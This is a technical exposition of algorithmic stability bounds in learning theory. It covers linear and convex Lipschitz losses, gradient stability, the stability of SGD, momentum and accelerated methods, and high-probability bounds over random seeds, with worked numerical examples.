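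The bound also depends on the choice of norm. If signed sums of n inputs can grow like n^(1/p) for some p between 1 and 2, instead of like √n, the stability term gains a factor of n^(1/p − 1/2). For p = 3/2 and n = 10,000, that factor is 4.6. For p = 1 it is √n, which removes the entire benefit of cancellation.

### Where the proof uses linearity

Multiplying the complexity by L is valid only because the loss on an example depends on w through the single number ⟨w, x⟩. A general convex Lipschitz loss can depend on w in many directions at once, so a small ball can be as complex as a large one.

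Rescaling Feldman's 2016 construction, which uses random subsets of nearly perpendicular unit vectors, shows this. Replacing the minimum loss of ½ with r/2 keeps the loss convex and 1-Lipschitz. With high probability, some w at distance r from the origin then has a generalisation gap of order r√(d/n), compared with r/√n for a linear predictor. Substituting r = α√(2n ln(2/δ)) gives a gap of order α√(2d ln(2/δ)), which matches the 2002 stability term when d = n.

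So the ball argument fails for general losses. The inequality γ ≤ Lα still holds, so every bound for uniform stability applies, and the resulting stability term is of order Lα ln(1/δ). Another proof might still give a better bound, so the next step is to look at the problems that make ln(1/δ) necessary for uniform stability.

### The worst-case problems and the norm

In the worst-case problem of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, the algorithm returns a whole loss function, which we can treat as a table with one entry for each possible example. Replacing a training example changes each entry by at most 5γ/8, so the algorithm is argument stable with α = 5γ/8 if the distance between two tables is the largest difference between their entries. Evaluating the loss means reading one entry, which is a linear operation, so this is an argument-stable linear prediction problem. Its generalisation gap still grows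 like α ln(1/δ). This growth does not contradict Liu and colleagues, because the matching norm for the inputs is the sum of absolute values, for which p = 1.

Dewasurendra reached the same conclusion about uniform stability with a similar problem that is also stable in the largest-entry norm. The learner assigns an amplitude to each of exponentially many random features, and replacing one training example changes no amplitude by more than γ. In both problems the output has more than 10^500 entries, and for some samples one replacement changes a large share of them, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new outputs is extremely large.

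A modified learner removes this obstacle. The data are still those of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, which have an enormous number of coin-flip features, with n = 10,000 and M = 1. A feature scores zero if at most 7,500 training examples have it, and each further example that has it adds α/2 to its score, up to a cap of 1/8. The learner gives the highest-scoring feature a weight equal to its lead over the second-highest score, and gives every other feature a weight of zero. The loss of these weights on an example is the largest weight among the features that the example lacks.

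- The loss is the largest of several entries of w, so it is convex and 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm.
- Replacing one training example changes each score by at most α/2 and therefore changes the lead of one feature over another by at most α. If the same feature leads before and after, its weight moves by at most α. If a different feature takes the lead, the old weight and the new one add up to at most α. Either way the Euclidean distance is at most α.
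- Suppose one feature exceeds the threshold by m and no other feature exceeds it. The weight is then at least αm/2, as long as the cap is not reached. Half of new examples lack the feature but at most a quarter of the training examples do, so the gap is at least αm/8.

The last event has the same probability as before, at least 1/(64 · 8^(m−1)). The gap therefore reaches order α ln(1/δ) with probability δ, even though the algorithm has Euclidean argument stability α and the loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz. The same construction works for larger n, and when α = 1/√n, the cap allows m up to √n/4. A bound of the form C(α + 1/√n)√ln(1/δ) would then be of order √m/√n, while the gap is m/(8√n), so the bound fails for large m whatever the constant C.

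The learned parameters do concentrate here, since on at least 15 of every 16 samples no feature passes the threshold and all the weights are zero. But the ball around the mean contains a weight vector for each feature, and the rare large gaps come from whichever feature happens to pass the threshold on that sample.

This learner is artificial, because the zero vector has zero loss on every example and so is a better choice. Dewasurendra suggests that extra structure such as convex optimisation may give smaller tails. Whether regularised ERM or SGD satisfies a √ln(1/δ) bound for every convex Lipschitz loss appears to be open.

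### Stability of gradients

Let ε be the largest change in the gradient on any test example when one training example is replaced. If the loss is β-smooth and the algorithm has argument stability α, then ε ≤ βα. Lei's bound on the gradient gap, ‖∇R(A(S)) − ∇R̂(A(S))‖, holds only on average over samples.

Uniform convergence gives high-probability bounds for gradients, but they depend on the dimension. According to *High-Probability Generalization Bounds for Pointwise Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Fan and Lei, 2024), the bounds that hold for all parameters at once are of order √(d ln(1/δ)/n). A sharper bound by Xu and Zeevi multiplies √(d/n) + d/n by the distance between the learned and the best parameters. This term shrinks as the learned parameters approach the best ones, but with d = n and a distance of 0.1 it is still 0.2.

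Fan and Lei replaced the dependence on d with stability, in the first high-probability bound of this kind. They extended the 2020 concentration inequality for weakly correlated terms from numbers to vectors, which is what a gradient requires. If no gradient is longer than L, the gradient gap is, with confidence 1 − δ and up to constants, at most

ε ln n ln(1/δ) + L √(ln(1/δ)/n).

They also introduced the separate stability parameters for each training example that the 2026 theorem uses.

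The sampling term's remaining weakness was its dependence on L, the largest possible gradient. *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)* (Zhu, Li and Liu, 2024) replaced L with the root mean square of the gradient over fresh examples, evaluated at the learned parameters. The proof splits each term as the 2026 proof does, and treats the parts that depend on a single example as an average of independent vectors. The change helps when the trained model fits nearly every example, since most gradients are then small.

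They make this precise with the strong growth condition, which requires the mean squared length of the examples' gradients to be at most a constant times the squared length of the population gradient. Every example's gradient is therefore zero wherever the population gradient is zero. The squared hinge loss satisfies the condition on linearly separable data with finitely many feature vectors. If ε is of order 1/n and training brings the empirical gradient to zero, the bound on the population gradient is of order (ln n)/n at fixed confidence, compared with 1/√n for the earlier bound.

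Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's theorem removes the factor ln n here too. With confidence 1 − δ,

gradient gap ≤ 84ε ln(e²/δ) + 2 √(V ln(e²/δ)/n) + 4L ln(e²/δ)/n,

where V is the variance of the gradient over fresh examples. The variance is the mean square minus the squared length of the population gradient, and the two can differ a lot when the best parameters lie on the boundary of the allowed set. Suppose every example there has the same gradient, of length 1. The mean square is 1 and the variance is 0, so the square-root term falls from 0.05 to nothing at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01.

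| Bound | Stability term | Sampling term | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Lei | ε ln n ln(1/δ) | L √(ln(1/δ)/n) | the dimension d |
| Zhu and colleagues | ε ln n ln(1/δ) | √(G ln(1/δ)/n) + L ln(1/δ)/n | L from the 1/√n term |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | ε ln(1/δ) | √(V ln(1/δ)/n) + L ln(1/δ)/n | the factor ln n, and the population gradient from G |

All entries leave out constants, and G is the mean square gradient.

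The toy problem shows how loose the constants are. Its gradient is w − z, so ε = 1/n = 0.0001 and V is at most ¼. The gradient gap is the distance between the sample average and the true mean, which is below about 0.013 on 99% of samples. The 2026 bound gives 0.084. Zhu and colleagues also state a bound of Fan and Lei's form with explicit constants, which gives 0.70.

For the running example, with ε = 0.01, the 2026 bound on the gradient gap is 5.6, which is uninformative because two gradients of length at most 1 differ by at most 2. The mean-square argument again gives a smaller bound. The weakly correlated terms are now vectors, but the mean squared length of their sum satisfies the same bound as before, so Chebyshev's inequality limits the gradient gap to 0.24 with 99% confidence.

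## When are gradient descent and SGD stable?

The strong-convexity proof gives α for the exact minimiser of a regularised objective. In practice, people train models with gradient descent or SGD, often without a penalty, and stop well short of the minimum. To find α for these methods, we track the distance between two runs on neighbouring samples step by step.

Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same seed. Let wₜ and w′ₜ be their parameters at step t, and let Dₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖, which is 0 at the start. With step size η, SGD picks an example z and moves to

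wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇ℓ(wₜ, z).

If the parameters must stay in a convex set, the method moves to the nearest point in the set after each gradient step. This projection never increases the distance between two runs.

In most steps, the two runs use the same example. When SGD picks the replaced example, each run moves by at most ηL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL. This happens with probability 1/n at each step, or about T/n times in T steps. At the other steps, the change in distance depends on the shape of the loss.

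### Smooth convex losses

For a convex and β-smooth loss, a step of size η ≤ 2/β on the same example never moves two points apart. To see this, take two points u and v, and let g be the difference between their gradients. Smoothness and convexity together imply ⟨u − v, g⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/β, so the gradient difference points partly along u − v. The squared distance after the step is therefore

‖u − v − ηg‖² = ‖u − v‖² − 2η⟨u − v, g⟩ + η²‖g‖² ≤ ‖u − v‖² − η(2/β − η)‖g‖²,

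and the last term cannot increase the distance if η ≤ 2/β.

The distance therefore grows only when SGD picks the replaced example. Hardt and colleagues add up these contributions and obtain, on average over the seeds,

E D_T ≤ 2LηT/n, and so γ ≤ 2L²ηT/n.

In the running example, one pass (T = n = 10,000) with η = 0.01 gives α ≤ 0.02, and ten passes give α ≤ 0.2. The bound depends only on the sum of the step sizes, so it is the same for ten passes with η = 0.001 as for one pass with η = 0.01. Returning the average of the parameter vectors from all steps halves the bound, because later steps affect fewer of those vectors. One pass then gives 0.01, the value of γ used throughout.

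If SGD goes through the data in a fixed order, it uses the replaced example exactly once per pass, so the distance after K passes is at most 2LηK, whatever the order. Full-batch gradient descent uses the gradient of the empirical risk and has no randomness. The gradients for two neighbouring samples differ by at most 2L/n at any point, so the distance after T steps is at most 2LηT/n.

Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, show that a linear loss attains this bound. The loss zw with z = ±1 is again an example. Gradient descent started at 0 reaches −ηT times the average of the examples, so flipping the sign of one example moves the result by exactly 2ηT/n.

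### Strongly convex losses

If the loss is also λ-strongly convex and η ≤ 1/β, a step on a shared example multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηλ. The average distance then satisfies

E Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηλ) E Dₜ + 2ηL/n.

The two effects balance when the distance is 2L/(λn), and a distance that starts at 0 never exceeds this value, regardless of the number of steps. With λ = 0.02 the bound is 0.01, the same as for the exact minimiser.

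The general argument for a solver that stops early required the solver to come within 0.00000025 of the objective's minimum. SGD doesn't need this accuracy to be stable, because its errors on the two samples are close to each other. Hardt and colleagues' proof covers SGD stopped after any number of steps.

In the toy problem, where λ = β = 1, the order of the data can matter a lot. In one pass with η = 0.01, replacing the last example moves the final guess by up to 0.01. If the replaced example comes halfway through, each of the remaining 5,000 steps shrinks its effect by 1%, leaving practically nothing. Averaged over all positions, the largest movement is 0.0001, the same as for the exact average of the data. But for a fixed order, α is 0.01, a hundred times larger.

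Decreasing step sizes remove this difference. With η = 1/t at step t, one pass of SGD on the toy problem returns the average of the examples, so α = 1/n whatever the order of the examples. For strongly convex losses, Hardt and colleagues prove that γ ≤ (2L² + βM)/(λn) when the step sizes are 1/(λt) and the examples are chosen at random. The extra term βM/(λn) comes from the first β/λ steps, which are too large to bring the runs closer together. SGD picks the replaced example during those steps with probability at most β/(λn). If it does, the loss changes by at most M.

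### Non-convex losses

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηβ. With η = 0.01 and β = 1, the factor over one pass of 10,000 steps can reach 1.01^10,000, or about 10^43, so a constant step size gives no useful bound.

Hardt and colleagues use steps of at most c/t instead, together with the observation that SGD usually runs for a while before it picks the replaced example. The proof has three parts:

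1. Choose a step t₀. With probability at least 1 − t₀/n, SGD has not picked the replaced example by then, and the two runs are still identical. Otherwise the loss changes by at most 1.
2. After t₀, each step t adds at most 2cL/(tn) to the average distance. Later steps can magnify this contribution by a factor of about (T/t)^(βc).
3. Adding up all the contributions gives

γ ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) (T/t₀)^(βc).

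With the best t₀, the bound grows like T^(βc/(βc + 1))/n, which is √T/n when β = c = 1. In the running example with these values, t₀ is 141 after one pass and the bound is 0.028. After 100 passes the bound is 0.28. With β = 10 and c = 1, the bound is 0.51 after one pass and exceeds 1 after slightly more than two.

The short steps also limit what training can achieve, because when L = 1 the parameters cannot move further than the sum of the step sizes. For steps of 1/t, that sum is about 10 after the first pass, and the next 99 passes add only another 4.6. A constant step of 0.01 lets the parameters move up to 100 in every pass.

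Some common training techniques improve these bounds. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and at rate r it replaces β in the growth factor with β − r. For β = 10 and r = 9, the bound after one pass falls from 0.51 to 0.028, though such strong decay also pulls the parameters hard towards zero. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which caps L. Dropout sets part of each update to zero at random, and if this shortens the updates on average by a factor s, the distance bound shrinks by the same factor.

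*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) allows longer steps for homogeneous networks. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive constant c multiplies its output by c^H. For example, a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no bias terms has H = 3. This rescaling does not change the sign of the output, so the predicted label depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

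Ma and colleagues therefore project the weights from both runs onto the unit sphere and compare their directions. For H = 3, a step of size η on the weights acts like a step of size η‖w‖ on the sphere. Their loss is max(0, −yŷ), where ŷ is the output and y = ±1 is the label. Because some labels are wrong, the training loss stays positive, so each small step shortens the weight vector on average. If its length falls like 1/√t, steps of order 1/√t on the weights become steps of order 1/t on the sphere, and the argument for non-convex losses applies. On an image-classification benchmark, they found that a standard network trained faster and reached higher test accuracy with steps proportional to 1/√t than with steps proportional to 1/t.

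The resulting bound again grows like a power of T divided by n, but the exponent can be very close to 1. In a small example from Ma and colleagues, it is 0.97. For n = 10,000 and a loss between 1 and 2.83, the bound is then 0.92 after one pass and stays useful only up to roughly 13,000 steps, or 1.3 passes, although the theorem allows several passes in principle.

### Losses with kinks

The hinge loss of a support vector machine is convex but not smooth, so a step on a shared example can move two runs apart. For example, suppose the loss is |w| and the two runs are at 0.001 and −0.001, where the slopes are 1 and −1. A step of size 0.01 takes the runs to −0.009 and 0.009, which increases their distance from 0.002 to 0.018.

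Bassily and colleagues bound this growth by working with the squared distance. Let aₜ be the largest difference, at any one point, between the gradients of the losses that the two runs use at step t. For SGD, aₜ is 0 when the step samples a shared example and at most 2L when it samples the replaced one. For full-batch gradient descent, aₜ is at most 2L/n at every step.

1. Expand the squared distance after the step:

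D²ₜ₊₁ ≤ D²ₜ − 2η⟨∇f(wₜ) − ∇f′(w′ₜ), wₜ − w′ₜ⟩ + η²‖∇f(wₜ) − ∇f′(w′ₜ)‖².
2. The last term is at most 4L²η², because both gradients have norm at most L.
3. The gradient difference in the middle term is the sum of ∇f(wₜ) − ∇f′(wₜ) and ∇f′(wₜ) − ∇f′(w′ₜ). The first part adds at most 2ηaₜDₜ to the bound. The second adds at most zero, because f′ is convex and so ⟨∇f′(wₜ) − ∇f′(w′ₜ), wₜ − w′ₜ⟩ ≥ 0.

The result is

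D²ₜ₊₁ ≤ D²ₜ + 4L²η² + 2ηaₜDₜ.

When aₜ = 0, the squared distance grows by at most 4L²η² per step, as if every step were at right angles to the current displacement, so after T such steps the distance is at most 2Lη√T.

To include the last term, let D be the largest distance reached in T steps and let A be the sum of the aₜ. Adding up the inequality until that distance is reached gives D² ≤ 4L²η²T + 2ηAD, and solving for D gives

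D ≤ 2Lη√T + 2ηA.

For gradient descent, A is at most 2LT/n. For SGD in a fixed order, A is at most 2L per pass, and for SGD with random draws, the average of A is at most 2LT/n. The bound is 2Lη√T + 4LηT/n in all three cases. It holds on average over the seeds for SGD with random draws, and always for the other two.

In the running example, one pass with η = 0.01 gives a bound of 2 + 0.04 = 2.04, compared with 0.02 in the smooth case. The 2.04 bound is vacuous because two points in the unit ball are never more than 2 apart. Taking more, smaller steps fixes this. The table keeps the sum of the step sizes at ηT = 100.

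| Passes | Step size η | Smooth loss: 2ηT/n | Kinks: 2η√T | Loss with kinks: total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With T = n² steps, the term for kinks falls to 0.02. Cutting the step size to a third, 0.00000033, brings the whole bound down to 0.02. The price is 10,000 passes over the data. Fewer steps would not do, because reducing η√T to 0.01 while keeping ηT at 100 requires √T = 10,000. (The effect on excess risk depends on the training error as well, which is a separate calculation.)

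### A problem that attains the bound

Bassily and colleagues also show that the term η√T is unavoidable. Their construction has two kinds of example. The first has the loss max(0, w₁ − ν, …, w_D − ν), where ν is a tiny positive number and D is the smaller of T and 1/η². The second has a linear loss with an extremely small slope, which pushes all D coordinates up slightly.

One sample consists entirely of examples of the first kind. Starting from zero, gradient descent sees a slope of 0 and never moves. In the neighbouring sample, one example is of the second kind, and the construction then proceeds as follows:

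1. The first step lifts all D coordinates just above ν, so they tie for the maximum.
2. At a tie, the gradient may be the slope of any of the tied pieces. Suppose the method uses the first coordinate, which moves down by about η.
3. The other coordinates are still tied, so the next step moves the second one down, and so on.

After T steps, T coordinates lie about η below zero, and the distance between the runs is about η√T. With η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this is 1, the radius of the unit ball. Returning the average of the parameter vectors reduces the distance only to about 0.58.

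For SGD with fewer steps than examples, the expected distance has a lower bound of order (T/n)η√T. The factor T/n arises because the runs can separate only if SGD has picked the replaced example. With 1,000 steps and random draws, the distance is 0 for about nine seeds in ten and up to about 0.3 for the rest.

The construction depends on the starting point and on how the method resolves ties. Bassily and colleagues note that a random starting point would keep the runs away from the kinks, and they leave open whether randomised methods can be equally unstable. The loss on the first kind of example also stays at 0 as the parameters move. Uniform stability is poor only if the loss on some possible example, perhaps one that the distribution never produces, changes as the parameters move in that direction, so this kind of instability need not cause overfitting.

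### From the first pass to the second

SGD generalises well in its first pass because each example is new when SGD reaches it, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. This reason does not involve stability. Nemirovski and Yudin (1983) used it to show that one pass with η of order 1/√n has excess risk of order 1/√n, whether or not the loss is smooth. The proof does not extend to a second pass, because the parameters then depend on every example.

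Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that the guarantee can fail as soon as the second pass ends. For any number of passes from 2 up to n, they constructed a convex Lipschitz problem on which SGD has excess risk of at least order

η√T + 1/(ηT),

up to a constant cap, with probability one half. The stability bound of Bassily and colleagues gives a matching upper bound on the average excess risk. With η = 1/√n and two passes, η√T is √2 however large n is. The result holds for any order of the data, including a new random order for each pass.

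The problem builds on Feldman's example of random subsets of nearly perpendicular vectors, in which some vector appears in none of the training subsets but in half of all new ones. Vansover-Hager and colleagues add a small second term to the loss. During the first pass, the parameters stay near zero, and tiny changes in them encode the examples seen so far. The gradient of the loss depends on this code. Once the code covers the whole sample, it determines a vector missing from every training subset, and the second term drives the parameters towards that vector. This cannot happen earlier, because the parameters cannot depend on examples that SGD has not yet used.

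If SGD draws examples at random with replacement, it takes about n ln n steps to see them all, or nine passes in the running example. The same lower bound holds once SGD has taken a small multiple of n ln n steps.

The example requires about 5 million parameters for 10,000 data points. For runs of at least 34 passes, the proof guarantees an excess risk of only min(η√T, 1)/24,000. The theorem therefore shows that the excess risk need not shrink as n grows, but not that it is large. For smooth losses, by contrast, two passes with η = 0.01 give an average gap of at most 0.04. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether linear predictors with a Lipschitz loss can overfit in this way.

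They also found a problem on which one pass of SGD with η = 1/√n reaches a population risk close to the best possible, but a training loss that exceeds its minimum by an amount that does not shrink with n. The generalisation gap, population risk minus training loss, is therefore large and negative. Stability cannot explain the low population risk here, because stability arguments work by showing that the two risks are close.

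### Averages over samples and examples

All the bounds so far use the Lipschitz constant L, the largest gradient on any example at any allowed parameters. For least squares with unrestricted parameters, L is infinite. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, remove this requirement by averaging over the samples instead of taking the worst one. Their on-average model stability ε is defined by

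ε² = (1/n) Σᵢ E‖A(S) − A(Sⁱ)‖²,

where Sⁱ is again the sample with a fresh example in place of zᵢ, and the average is over the samples and the seeds.

For a loss that is β-smooth and never negative, the gradient is small wherever the loss is small. A step of length ‖∇ℓ‖/β against the gradient lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2β), and the loss cannot fall below 0, so ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2βℓ. The loss itself can therefore take the place of L. Lei and Ying obtain

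E[gap] ≤ ε √(2β E R̂) + βε²/2,

where R̂ is the training loss of the learned parameters. The loss does not have to be convex for this step.

The toy problem with normally distributed data has infinite α and γ, but with standard deviation 1 and n = 10,000 its ε is only 0.00014. The training loss is about ½, so the bound on the average gap is also 0.00014. The true average gap is 0.0001.

For SGD on smooth convex losses with steps of at most 2/β, they prove

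ε² ≤ 8eβ (1 + T/n) (η²/n) Σₜ E R̂(wₜ).

The sum runs over all the steps, so stability improves when the training loss falls quickly. For one pass with η = 0.01 and β = 1, the bound on the average gap is 0.0095 if the training loss is 0.1 both on average over the steps and at the end. If both losses are 0.001, the bound is 0.0001, about 200 times smaller than the 0.02 obtained from L = 1.

Lei and Ying also cover losses between the smooth and kinked cases, such as the hinge loss raised to the power 1.5, whose gradient is continuous but changes very fast near one point. For this loss the extra distance is of order η²√T instead of η√T. With η = 0.01 and one pass, that is 0.01 instead of 1, ignoring constants.

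In another extension they require only the empirical risk to be convex, not the loss on each example. This covers methods that train a classifier to rank positive examples above negative ones, where the loss for a single example can be non-convex although the average is convex. The extension again requires the loss to be Lipschitz. For one pass with η = 0.01 and L = β = 1, the root mean square distance is at most 0.14, compared with the average of 0.02 when the loss on each example is convex.

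Like the other averaged notions of stability, a small ε bounds only the average gap and does not rule out rare failures.

### Momentum and acceleration

Most practical versions of SGD use momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Polyak's version keeps a running sum mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) and moves by −ηmₜ. With μ = 0.9, each gradient eventually counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times. Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation.

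Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, give on-average stability bounds for smooth convex losses and all 0 ≤ μ < 1. They report that an earlier uniform stability bound for SGD with Polyak's momentum required strong convexity and, with typical settings, a μ of at most about 1/√(nT), which is 0.0001 for one pass in the running example. Their bound on the root mean square distance grows with μ by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2), which is about 32 for μ = 0.9.

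Much of this factor comes from momentum's longer effective steps. A fairer comparison sets η = 0.001 for μ = 0.9 and η = 0.01 for plain SGD, so that each gradient has the same total effect. If the training losses are equal, the momentum bound is then about 5 times larger after one pass and 1.3 times larger after 100. The theorem also limits the step size η, to at most 0.0025/β for μ = 0.9.

Nesterov's accelerated method also uses momentum but computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one. With full-batch gradients and a momentum parameter that rises towards 1, its training error on a smooth convex problem falls like 1/T², compared with 1/T for gradient descent. Chen and colleagues proved that the method's uniform stability on quadratic losses is of order T²/n and conjectured the same for all smooth convex losses.

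*Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* (Attia and Koren, 2021) disproved the conjecture by constructing convex, smooth and Lipschitz problems on which the instability grows exponentially with the number of steps T and reaches a constant after order ln n steps.

On a quadratic loss the curvature is the same everywhere, and two nearby runs drift apart only slowly. They can separate much faster when the curvature changes along the way. Attia and Koren illustrate this in one dimension with a momentum parameter of 0.9, η = 1/β, and a repeating pattern of two steps through a flat region and one through a region of maximum curvature. If the runs are 1 apart before a curved step, that step brings them to the same point but at different speeds. The next two flat steps carry them 0.9 and then 1.71 apart, with their order reversed. The distance therefore grows by a factor of 1.71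 every three steps. Starting from 1/n = 0.0001, it reaches 1 after about 52 steps, whereas two gradient descent runs with β = L = 1 and the same step size would be at most 0.01 apart. The main part of their proof constructs a single convex function that produces such a pattern.

Lei and colleagues explain that their 2026 bounds do not contradict Attia and Koren's result because the bounds concern randomly chosen examples and average over samples, whereas Attia and Koren use exact gradients and the worst pair of samples. For Nesterov's momentum with any schedule of parameters between 0 and 1, they show that the on-average distance grows at most polynomially with the number of steps.

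Faster training unavoidably brings some loss of stability. Suppose a method has uniform stability s/n after T steps, where s depends on T but not on n. Its average excess risk is at most its training error plus s/n. For some constant c, no method can guarantee an excess risk below c/√n on every convex problem, so on some problem the training error is at least c/√n − s/n. This holds for every n, and taking n = (2s/c)² gives a training error of at least c²/(4s).

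Gradient descent on smooth losses achieves this trade-off up to constants, since its s is proportional to ηT and its training error is proportional to 1/(ηT). A method with training error of order 1/T² must have s of order at least T². Attia and Koren left open whether any accelerated method comes close to this limit on all smooth convex losses, or at least has instability that grows only polynomially with T.

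## When do bounds for SGD hold with high probability over its own random choices?

Suppose once more that the correct answer to every question is "no" and that no question occurs twice. With probability p = 0.01 over its random seed, an algorithm memorises, answering "no" to its stored training questions and "yes" to everything else. Otherwise it answers "no" to every question. Replacing one training example matters only if the algorithm memorises, so the change in loss, averaged over seeds, is at most 0.01. This is the running example's stability value in the sense that Hardt and colleagues use for SGD. The gap averaged over seeds is also 0.01, but in one run out of a hundred the gap is 1, on every sample and however large n is.

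The earlier algorithm, which rarely memorised, had γ = 1 because its failures depended on the sample. Here they depend on the seed, so averaging over seeds makes γ small. Average stability therefore cannot imply a bound of order γ ln(1/θ) for all but a fraction θ of seeds. At θ = 0.005, such a bound would be about 0.05, but this algorithm has a gap of 1 on 1% of seeds.

Gaps can also cancel across seeds, as they did across samples in an earlier example. If the seed is a coin flip that chooses between the memorising rule and the same rule with its answers swapped, the loss on any question averages ½ over the seeds, so the average loss is perfectly stable even though every run has a gap of 1 or −1.

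In some applications the average over seeds is the right quantity. Feldman and Vondrák apply their bound to private prediction, a setting introduced by Dwork and Feldman, where an algorithm keeps its model hidden and answers each question with fresh randomness. If the memorising algorithm drew a new seed for each question, it would be wrong on 1% of new questions. The difficulty arises when one seed determines a model that people then use many times, as with SGD.

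### Counting the draws

SGD is better behaved because no single random choice has much influence. For a smooth convex loss and a constant step size η ≤ 2/β, only draws of the replaced example can move two runs apart, by at most 2Lη each. If SGD draws it N times in T steps, then

‖w_T − w′_T‖ ≤ 2LηN.

N is the number of successes in T independent tries with probability 1/n each, so its mean is m = T/n. Its tail follows from Bernstein's inequality. A sum of independent terms with total variance v, none of which can exceed its mean by more than 1, exceeds its own mean by s or more with probability at most exp(−s²/(2v + 2s/3)). The variance of N is at most m, and so

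P(N ≥ m + s) ≤ exp(−s²/(2m + 2s/3)).

Setting the right-hand side to θ and solving for s gives, for all but a fraction θ of seeds,

N ≤ m + √(2m ln(1/θ)) + (2/3) ln(1/θ).

The square-root term accounts for ordinary random fluctuation and dominates after many passes. The last term accounts for rare, extreme random draws and matters most in the first few passes.

For one pass over 10,000 examples, m = 1. Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability of drawing a given example 10 or more times by 0.00004, and the exact binomial probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about one seed in nine million. With η = 0.01 and L = 1, ten draws would allow a distance of 0.2, compared with an average of 0.02. For 99% of seeds, SGD draws the example at most four times, which limits the distance to 0.08.

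A fixed data order removes this randomness, since the distance after K passes is then at most 2LηK. The same bound holds if SGD reshuffles the data before each pass, as most practitioners do. However, Feldman and Vondrák noted in 2019 that very little was known about the training error of shuffled SGD.

### One pair of samples or all pairs

To turn these distances into a bound on the gap, fix the seed. SGD is then a deterministic algorithm, and the bounds for deterministic algorithms apply to it if, for this seed, it is stable on all pairs of neighbouring samples. Seeds for which stability fails add their probability θ to the failure probability δ over the sample. Feldman and Vondrák use this argument for SGD on smooth losses, and Bassily and colleagues state it for any randomised algorithm whose seed is independent of the data. If the parameters lie in a ball of radius R, then with probability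 at least 1 − δ − θ over the sample and the seed,

|gap| ≤ c ( Lα ln n ln(n/δ) + LR √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where c is a constant. The 2026 theorem of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen reduces ln n ln(n/δ) to ln(1/δ) here too, because the argument works with any bound for deterministic algorithms.

In the preprint of Bassily and colleagues' paper, the distance must stay below α with probability 1 − θ for each pair of neighbouring samples separately, but in the published version it must, with the same probability, stay below α for all pairs at once.

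It is too weak a condition to require stability with high probability for each pair of samples separately. Suppose that each of 2.5 million training examples has a million features, each present with probability 1/2 independently of the others. A model is a choice of one feature, and its loss is 1 on examples that have the feature and 0 on the rest. The algorithm counts the training examples that lack each feature, adds independent exponential noise with mean 200 to each count, and chooses the feature with the highest total. Replacing one example changes each count by at most 1, so with the same seed it can change the choice only if the chosen feature leads by less than 2. For any given pair of samples that differ in one example, the probability of such a small lead is at most 2/200 = 1%.

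The chosen feature has a population risk of ½, but its training loss is usually more than three standard deviations lower. A model fixed in advance would have a training loss that low on about one sample in 700. With more data and more features, the number of standard deviations can grow without limit while the 1% stays the same, so no constant c makes the bound true. The loss is also convex and 1-Lipschitz if the j-th unit vector represents feature j and the loss is the largest weight among the features that an example has. The algorithm meets the condition but violates the bound because different seeds are unstable on different pairs, and almost every seed is unstable on some pair.

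For SGD, a union bound over the n examples extends the bound from one pair of neighbouring samples to all pairs at once. There may be infinitely many pairs, but the bound 2LηN depends on the pair only through N, the number of times SGD draws the position where the two samples differ. The seed determines these n counts independently of the data. After one pass over 10,000 examples, the probability that any count reaches 10 is at most 10,000 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.001. So for about 99.9% of seeds, the distance is at most 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 for all pairs.

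The table gives the upper bound from Bernstein's inequality on the number of draws, at 99% confidence over the seed, for n = 10,000. The last column replaces θ with θ/n so that the bound holds for all the examples at once.

| Passes | Average draws | One given example | All 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 21 | 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 132 | 157 |

The price of randomness is a factor of order ln(n/θ) in the first pass, and it fades as the passes accumulate.

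The linear-prediction bound of Liu and colleagues also requires a value of α that holds for the seed in question, because its proof uses α at every step. A bound that holds only on average over seeds, such as Hardt and colleagues', is not enough.

### A tail step in the proof for losses with kinks

When the loss has kinks, the distance after T steps is at most 2Lη√T + 4LηN, where N is the number of steps that draw the differing example. Bassily and colleagues bound N by T/n + √T, and their preprint states that N exceeds this bound with probability at most exp(−n/2). With s = √T and v = T/n, the proof uses the exponent s²/(2v), which is Bernstein's exponent without the term 2s/3 in the denominator. Dropping that term is safe only when √T is small compared with the mean T/n, which requires far more than n² steps.

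For T = n = 10,000, the event is that SGD draws a given example at least 101 times, when the mean is 1. The preprint bounds the probability by e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is too small, because the actual probability is about e⁻³⁷⁰. Bernstein's inequality gives a bound of e⁻¹⁴⁶. The published version multiplies the preprint's bound by n to cover all pairs at once, but keeps the exponent and defers the proof to the full version.

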